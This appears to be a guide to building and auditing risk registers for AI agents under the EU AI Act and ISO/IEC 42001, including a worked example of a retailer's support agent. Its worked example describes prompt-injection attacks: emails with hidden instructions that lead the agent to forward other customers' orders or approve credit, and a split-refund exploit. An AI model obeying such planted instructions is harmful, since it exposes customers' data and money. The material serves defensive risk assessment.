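An auditor can follow the chain in both directions. They might start from the row above and ask to see the check refuse an email, which shows whether the row is true. They might also pick one of the agent's access tokens in the live system and look for the rows that cover it, to see whether the register is complete. The second test reveals more, because a team can prepare excellent evidence for every risk it has listed and still have forgotten a tool.

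Auditors also assess a control's design separately from its operation over time. The recipient check may be well designed, but if someone switched it off for two weeks in October to clear a backlog, it did not operate for the whole period. The logs can reveal this gap, which a test from September can't, provided the check records each decision, the version of its rules and any time it was not running.

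The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep their technical documentation for ten years, but their automatic logs for a minimum of six months. A company that deletes its logs after six months could have no evidence to support its documentation for the remaining nine and a half years. It should separately save the log extracts that support each row, with personal data removed where possible.

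An auditor will also want the list of risks the team dropped, which shows whether the team rejected a risk or never thought of it.

### Registers as files

Many companies keep registers in spreadsheets. A spreadsheet can hold every field above, but copies multiply, and it is often hard to establish what the register contained on the day of an incident. Software teams solved a similar problem with version control, which stores every version of a file along with who changed it, when and why. The GovTech register behind ARCvisor already exists in this form. An organisation can do the same with its own rows by writing each one as structured text:

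```
id: EMAIL-04
element: email_dispatch
config_version: 14
risk: marketing_without_consent
control: recipient_check
evidence: tests/2026-09-14-recipients.json
evidence_expires: 2027-03-14
risk_owner: head_of_client_communications
accepted_by: head_of_compliance
```

A program can compare this file with the agent's configuration. If a developer adds a tool that no row covers, the program can block the new version's release until somebody adds a row for it. It can also warn the owner a month before the evidence expires. If an incident occurs, an investigator can later retrieve the register as it was that day, along with the configuration it described.

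Version control has limits as evidence, because in common systems an administrator may be able to rewrite the history, and users can enter any author's name on a change. The company should therefore block rewriting, require signed changes and have a second person approve each one. Passwords and keys must stay out of the files. Compliance staff will usually need a form that generates the text for them, because few will want to edit it directly.

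Some parts of a configuration, such as a vendor's model or the functions on a remote tool server, also change without anyone editing the files. A daily job can fetch the current tools and token scopes and report any difference from the register. This would catch the spare Gmail permissions in the inventory example, but it could miss a change to a model if the vendor kept the same name.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 adds

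ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI across an organisation. It covers the processes for managing the register more than the register's contents. Organisations that follow it must define roles, assess risks at planned intervals and after significant changes, consider effects on individuals and society, carry out internal audits, report the results to senior management and correct what went wrong.

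The standard's most useful document for an auditor is the Statement of Applicability. In it, the organisation must explain which of the 38 reference controls in the standard's annex it uses and why it has left out the others. A company with no process for recording AI incidents, for example, has to justify that in writing.

The standard doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or specify which permissions an agent should have. A certificate means that an outside body has examined the organisation's management system within a stated scope, usually by sampling its work, and not that anyone has tested a particular agent. A customer who receives a vendor's certificate should ask whether the scope includes the product they are buying, and should request the test results either way.

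Certification may do little for a small company with two simple agents beyond making customers' questionnaires easier to answer. The company can adopt the standard's useful habits without paying for the certificate. The standard is more valuable to a company with dozens of agents and several departments, because it makes somebody responsible for noticing when a department stops updating its rows in the record.

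### Changes that should reopen an assessment

A row is reliable only while the configuration it describes still exists. Six kinds of change should send an assessor back to it.

| Change | Example | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | The online shop connects its support agent to a parcel-tracking service | New sources of untrusted data, and new combinations with existing tools |
| Wider permission | The agent's refund limit rises from $100 to $500 | Impact scores and approval points |
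| New model version | The vendor replaces the model | Every test result that depended on the old model's behaviour |
| Altered instructions | Someone shortens the prompt and removes the rule on eligibility | Every row that lists the instructions as a control |
| Accumulated memory | The agent has saved six months of notes | Tests repeated with the current memory and with an empty one |
| New user group | An agent built for staff opens to customers | Who can instruct the agent, whom it affects, and its legal class |

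New users can include AI agents. Albu reports that the FCA wants firms to prepare for customers who send their own AI agents, including by working out how to recognise such an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. A bank's support agent could therefore gain a new kind of user without the bank changing anything.

A new tool or permission can also bring an agent within the scope of financial regulation. The FCA warns that some products may evolve until they need authorisation, and says it will keep assessing services as they change. For example, an agent that only explains loans might be unregulated at launch but need authorisation once it can arrange them. When an agent's permissions widen, the review should therefore check whether it now needs authorisation, as well as assess the technical change.

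Most changes don't require repeating the whole assessment. The chain shows which rows depend on the part that changed, and the type of control shows how urgently they need retesting. If the asset manager installs a new model, the recipient check still refuses the same addresses, so that row needs only a short retest. For a row that relies on the model following its instructions, none of the earlier evidence applies any more. Later changes therefore take less work to assess when software enforces the controls, which is another reason to prefer such controls.

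#### Drift

Memory is the hardest trigger to apply because the agent saves one note at a time, so no single moment marks the change. Its behaviour may drift, meaning that it changes gradually without anyone deciding that it should. WilmerHale includes drift among the things the FCA expects firms to understand and monitor.

A company can set a numerical limit for reopening the assessment instead of waiting for an event. Suppose a control blocked an attempted action in 2% of an agent's tasks during testing, and the agent now handles 500 tasks a week. The company should expect about 10 such tasks a week. If tasks are independent, the standard deviation is the square root of 500 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 3.1. A week with 20 or more would be over three standard deviations above the average, which is unlikely to be chance and should reopen the assessment. No harm has occurred, since the control blocked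 every attempt, but safety now depends more on the control than it did when the company accepted the risk.

The company should always compare the weekly count with the tested baseline. If it compared each week's count only with the previous week's, the count could rise gradually from 10 to 30 over several months without triggering a review.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, and a deployer that made the modification may take on the provider's duties. Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change, after the system has gone on the market or into service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose that the provider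 assessed.

Under the Act, a change to a system that continues to learn doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. This rule works well for a planned update with known limits, but it is much harder to apply to an agent that picks its own steps and remembers earlier work. Four changes to an agent that ranks job applicants illustrate this.

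| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The provider corrects a spelling mistake in the interview invitations | No, because compliance and purpose stay the same |
| The provider installs a new model version under a documented plan, and it passes the planned tests | Probably not |
| The agent remembers which candidates recruiters rejected, and its rankings start to favour one age group | Probably, if the provider's plan did not cover it |
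| A customer uses the agent to evaluate current employees | Yes, if the provider assessed it only for recruitment |

The age-group case is the difficult one because nobody released a new version, so the modification has no obvious date, and each saved note was harmless. The provider might argue that it had foreseen the agent would learn from recruiters. A regulator could answer that the provider had not foreseen discrimination, and that the rankings no longer meet the requirements. The regulator would have the better argument, because otherwise a provider could exempt every later change by writing "the agent may adapt" in its documentation, which would make the definition pointless.

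The opposite reading, under which every new note could be a substantial modification, is also unworkable because the provider would need a new conformity assessment every day.

Providers should define the permitted changes narrowly enough to test. The provider of the recruitment agent could state that memory may store recruiters' preferred formats and interview times but not their opinions of candidates, that the agent may use only five listed tools, and that the gap in selection rates between age groups must stay below a set figure. While the agent stays within those limits, the provider has good evidence that the changes were planned. If it goes beyond them, software should stop the agent until someone decides whether the change is substantial. This also answers Nannini and colleagues' concern about untraceable drift. No court has yet ruled on such a plan. The Act requires the Commission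 to issue guidelines on substantial modification, and providers should revisit their limits in light of them.

A company should reopen its own assessment much sooner than Article 3(23) requires. A coding agent that gains permission to delete live databases needs a review the same day, even though its legal class usually stays the same.

### The objection that this is paperwork

The Bank of England and FCA survey suggested that organisations are already better at writing documents than at monitoring their systems, and critics can argue that a detailed register could make this worse. A company with 40 agents and 25 relevant risks per agent would have 1,000 rows. At 15 minutes per row, a quarterly review would take 250 hours, and tired reviewers would soon be copying last quarter's answers.

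Much of the record can be filled in automatically, with the list of tools taken from the live configuration, the permissions from the tokens, and the evidence from tests and logs. A person then reviews only the rows where something has changed or expired, which might be 50 in a quarter instead of 1,000. If the register also controls releases, a developer who ignores it can't deploy a new tool.

Supervision may also move in this direction. The FCA is implementing the recommendations of the Mills Review of AI in financial services. According to Slaughter and May, the review anticipates that firms' reporting will move from periodic returns towards continuous, event-triggered data. A firm with a structured register could supply such data far more easily than one with a folder of signed documents.

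Automation does more to reduce the effort of keeping a register than to improve its substance. A log could show that a reviewer approved every one of the asset manager's emails, but the emails would still have been unlawful. Somebody has to ask whether the control addresses the risk at all, because data from a control can't show that it was the right one. A company should therefore automate the fields that record facts, such as versions, permissions and test dates, and spend its reviewers' time on the reasons for the scores and the choice of controls. If it can't do that for every row, it should start with the severe and irreversible risks and give the rest a simpler entry, because a short register that people check is more useful than a complete one filled in by copying.

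## One agent assessed under three configurations

The example below takes an online retailer's agent through the whole process. The retailer, the agent and all the scores are invented. The retailer sells household appliances and camping equipment to customers in the EU. It built the agent itself on a commercial model, and the agent answers about 500 customers a day.

In configuration A, the agent reads the help pages and the customer's order history and answers questions in a chat window. In configuration B, it also reads incoming email, sends email, and issues refunds of up to €50 without approval. Configuration C has the same tools and permissions as B, but the retailer has added a sentence to the instructions: "If a customer asks to pay later, decide whether they can be trusted to pay."

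### The inventory

| Field | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Answer questions | Answer questions and settle small complaints | Same as B, and judge who may pay later |
| Data reached | Help pages; the logged-in customer's orders | Help pages; incoming email; any customer's orders | Same as B |
| Actions | Reply in the chat | Also email any address and refund up to €50 at a time to the card used for the order | Same as B |
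| Reversibility | The agent can correct itself in the chat | Nobody can recall an email, and the retailer may have to pursue a customer for a wrong refund | Also, a wrongly refused customer may have gone without the purchase |
| Limits | 1,000 order lookups a day | Same as A, with no limit on the number of refunds | Same as B |
| Approval points | None | Refunds above €50 | Also, accounts staff activate paying later |
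| Affected people | The customer in the chat | Any customer, and anyone with an email address | Also, people who ask to pay later |

The entry for data reached shows a change that nobody requested. In A, the customer has logged in, and software outside the model returns only that person's orders. People who send an email haven't logged in, so the retailer let the lookup accept any order number. Adding email therefore also gave the agent access to every customer's orders.

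C needs no new tool for its new task because the agent can already look at the customer's past orders and payments, then email a yes or no to the accounts team.

### Capabilities

Configuration A has five of the ARC Framework's capabilities, which are planning, tool use, natural language communication, official communication, and file and data management. Official communication applies because the chat answers reach customers in the retailer's name without anyone checking them. Configuration B adds business transactions and other programmatic interfaces because it issues refunds through a payment company's system. Configuration C adds no further capabilities.

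Khoo and colleagues' printed register therefore gives 33 risks for A and 36 each for B and C. Permission to email any address adds no entries, because A already had the official communication capability. Judging people's finances adds none either, because ARC has no capability for making decisions about people. The assessor has to write that risk separately and use the scores to show how much more harm B and C could do. B fails two tests for dangerous combinations, the lethal trifecta and Meta's Rule of Two, but neither test distinguishes B from C.

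### Scales and scores

The retailer defines its scales before anyone scores a risk.

| Score | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A customer has to ask again | Less than once in ten years |
| 2 | A customer loses up to €100, or the retailer up to €1,000 | Less than once a year |
| 3 | A customer loses more than €100 or has private data exposed, or the retailer loses up to €10,000 | About once a year |
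| 4 | Hundreds of customers have data exposed or suffer unfair treatment, or the retailer loses more than €10,000 | About once a month |
| 5 | Most customers suffer harm, or the retailer could fail | Every week |

A risk needs treatment if it scores at least 3 for both impact and likelihood, or 5 for impact regardless of likelihood. The results table gives impact first and likelihood second, with the risks that need treatment in bold. Each risk has a source, a failure mode and a hazard, as ARC requires. The last column shows configuration B after the retailer has narrowed one permission.

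| Risk | Source; failure mode; hazard | A | B | C | B, narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer costs a customer money | Official communication; agent failure; misrepresentation | **3/4** | **3/4** | **3/4** | **3/4** |
| The agent reveals other customers' orders | File and data management; external manipulation; data | 3/1 | **4/4** | **4/4** | 3/2 |
| The logs don't show why the agent acted | Monitoring; resource malfunction; misrepresentation | 2/3 | **3/3** | **4/3** | **3/3** |
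| Repeated lookups slow the order system | File and data management; agent failure; application | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| Customers trick the agent into paying refunds they aren't owed | Business transactions; external manipulation; illegal activities | n/a | **4/3** | **4/3** | **4/3** |
| The agent unfairly refuses credit to a group of customers | Instructions; agent failure; discriminatory content, which includes biased decisions | n/a | n/a | **4/3** | n/a |
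| **Risks that need treatment** | | 1 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| **AI Act class** | | Transparency duties | Transparency duties | High-risk | Transparency duties |

### Configuration A

The only risk in A that needs treatment is a wrong answer. Suppose the agent tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a washing machine when she has 30. She misses the deadline and loses more than €100, so the impact is 3. The retailer estimates that one answer in 1,000 is wrong about something important, and that one in ten of those costs the customer a significant amount. With 15,000 answers a month, a costly error would happen once or twice a month, so the likelihood is 4. One of the register's controls is to let users check an answer against its source, and the agent could support this by linking to the relevant help page.

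The risk of revealing another customer's orders scores 1 for likelihood because software outside the model decides whose orders to return, and a persuasive chat message can't change that.

The logs record messages and tool calls but not the text of the pages the agent read, so about once a year staff will be unable to tell whether a disputed answer came from the model or from an outdated help page, and will pay the customer a few hundred euros to settle. Repeated lookups could slow the order system, but the daily limit makes a costly slowdown unlikely.

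### From A to B

B is riskier under IMDA's risk factors because the agent now receives data from strangers, can change things as well as read them, and takes actions that are hard to reverse.

The risk of revealing customers' orders increases the most. The retailer's order numbers run in sequence, so a stranger could send an email with hidden instructions to look up several hundred orders and forward the results. The limit of 1,000 lookups a day keeps the impact at 4, provided somebody notices within a day or two. Anyone can send such an email, but the retailer rates the likelihood 4 instead of 5 because it expects the model to refuse many of these requests.

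Customers could also get around the refund limit, because the payment tool checks each refund but not the total for the order. A customer could get back the full price of a €600 washing machine in twelve payments of €50. If someone described the trick on a forum and 20 customers copied it, the retailer would lose €12,000. The retailer scores this risk 4 for impact and 3 for likelihood.

One of the register's controls for business transactions requires the user to confirm each transaction, but this would not help because a dishonest customer would confirm their own refund. A better option from the register is to let the agent only propose transactions and have a separate controller carry them out. The controller could add up all the refunds for an order before paying.

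The impact of the gap in the logs also rises, from 2 to 3. If customers' data has leaked, the retailer will need to know whose it was, and investigating without a full record could cost thousands of euros.

None of this changes the agent's class under the AI Act. Nannini and colleagues put looking up orders and processing refunds in the same customer-service category, which normally has only transparency duties. If the retailer reviewed the agent only when the legal class changed, it would miss three of the four risks that now need treatment.

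### From B to C

The new sentence in the instructions brings the agent under point 5(b) of Annex III, which covers AI systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission defines creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay, and says an evaluation may use payment behaviour. A credit score can be a number, a ranking or a label, so a "yes" or "no" in an email is enough to count as one.

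The accounts team's involvement doesn't change this. The retailer also can't use the exemption for preparatory tasks, because the agent profiles customers by evaluating their finances and reliability. Because the retailer developed the agent, it has the duties of both a provider and a deployer.

The exact task matters. If customers email the necessary documents, the agent could do everything in the next table with B's tools. The answers follow the Commission's draft.

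| Task | Does point 5(b) cover it? |
|---|---|
| Explain the pay-later form and how an answer might affect approval | No |
| Handle complaints about refusals without reassessing the customer | No |
| Check payslips and identity documents for forgery | No, even if someone later uses the result in a credit decision |
| Set the fee for paying later, using another system's credit score | No |
| Judge whether a person can pay, and set the fee | Yes |
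| Judge whether a person can pay, and also look for fraud | Yes, unless detecting fraud is the main purpose |

The technical assessment changes less than the legal one. The retailer adds the risk that the agent unfairly refuses credit to a group of customers, for example because it treats certain postcodes as a sign of unreliability. About 400 people a month ask to pay later, so this could affect hundreds before anyone noticed, and the retailer rates the impact 4. The impact of the gap in the logs also rises to 4, because staff might not be able to work out what caused the refusals.

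The likelihood of 3 for unfair refusals is mostly a guess, because nobody has tested the agent on credit decisions. The instruction is vague, since "can be trusted to pay" doesn't specify what evidence the agent should use. GovTech Singapore's list of baseline risks cites research in which underspecified prompts were twice as likely to perform worse after a change to the model or prompt. The retailer therefore expects a new model version to introduce a pattern of unfair refusals about once a year. It should replace this guess with test results before it launches C.

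The technical scores alone might not have shown how much had changed. If the retailer had required a likelihood of at least 4 for treatment, as in the Researcher example, only wrong answers and revealed orders would have needed it in both B and C, even though C would still be high-risk under the Act.

The legal assessment would not cover everything either. According to the draft guidelines, a system with a high-risk purpose is high-risk whatever else it does, but the compliance check should cover only that purpose. The check would therefore probably leave out the refund loophole. The retailer still can't ignore email when it assesses the credit function, because a customer who writes to ask to pay later could hide an instruction to approve the request in the same message. The retailer could prevent this by basing the credit judgement only on payment records, not the text of the customer's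 emails.

### Narrowing one permission in B

Suppose the retailer narrows B's order lookup. When an email arrives, the mail server checks that the sender's address is genuine, and the lookup opens only the orders registered to that address. The agent can still email anyone and issue the same refunds.

An attacker who writes from their own address can now see only their own orders. To see another customer's, they would have to forge that customer's address and get past the mail server's check, and each forged address would open only one account. The impact of revealing orders falls from 4 to 3 and the likelihood from 4 to 2, so the risk no longer passes the threshold. Three risks now need treatment instead of four, and the legal class stays the same.

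The change inconveniences customers who write from a different address, because they must log in or wait for an employee. It also does nothing to stop the refund trick, which works on a customer's own orders. The new likelihood depends on the mail server's check, so the retailer should test that check by sending forged emails. If some get through and the likelihood rises to 3, the risk will need treatment again.

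### Two judgements that competent assessors could dispute

#### One refund or many

The score for undeserved refunds covers a series of refunds. Another assessor might score each refund separately, since the agent decides on them one at a time. A loss of €50 has an impact of 2, and the likelihood would be 5 if dishonest customers succeed every week, so the risk would fall below the threshold.

| | Scored as a series | Scored one at a time |
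|---|---|---|
| Undeserved refunds | 4/3, needs treatment | 2/5, no treatment |
| Risks that need treatment in B | 4 | 3 |
| Risks that need treatment in C | 5 | 4 |
| Refund loophole | The retailer has to deal with it | The retailer can leave it open |

Separate scores make more sense for honest mistakes, which are unlikely to cluster, than for fraud, which a dishonest customer can repeat for as long as it works. The register entry should therefore specify which event the score describes. If the retailer limited refunds without approval to €50 per order, the same 20 customers could take only €1,000. The impact would then be 2 even for the whole series, and both assessors would agree that the risk no longer needs treatment.

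#### Whether paying later is an essential service

Point 5 of Annex III concerns access to essential services. The Commission's draft treats offering loans and credit as essential, as well as payment services that include credit as an extra feature. It excludes "special loans, such as leisure/travel loans". One assessor could therefore argue that paying later for a refrigerator is essential credit, and another could compare paying later for a tent to a leisure loan.

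For this retailer, the first assessor has the stronger case. Under the draft, a system intended for both essential and non-essential services is high-risk, and the provider has to show that its system is only for non-essential ones. The retailer can't show that, because it lets customers pay later for both refrigerators and tents.

The outcome could be different if the retailer offered paying later only for camping equipment.

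| | If the credit is essential | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act class | High-risk | Transparency duties |
| Duties for high-risk systems | Apply from 2 December 2027 | Do not apply |
| Data protection law | Applies | Applies |
| Risks that need treatment in C | 5 | 5 |

The second assessor's position depends on guidelines that are still in draft and on the retailer keeping the restriction. If the marketing team later extended the pay-later offer to washing machines, the agent would become high-risk with no change to its tools or instructions. The retailer should therefore record the restriction in the inventory and have software enforce it, so that nobody can extend the offer without reopening the assessment. The retailer still has to test the agent for unfair refusals, because that risk passes the threshold whichever assessor is right.
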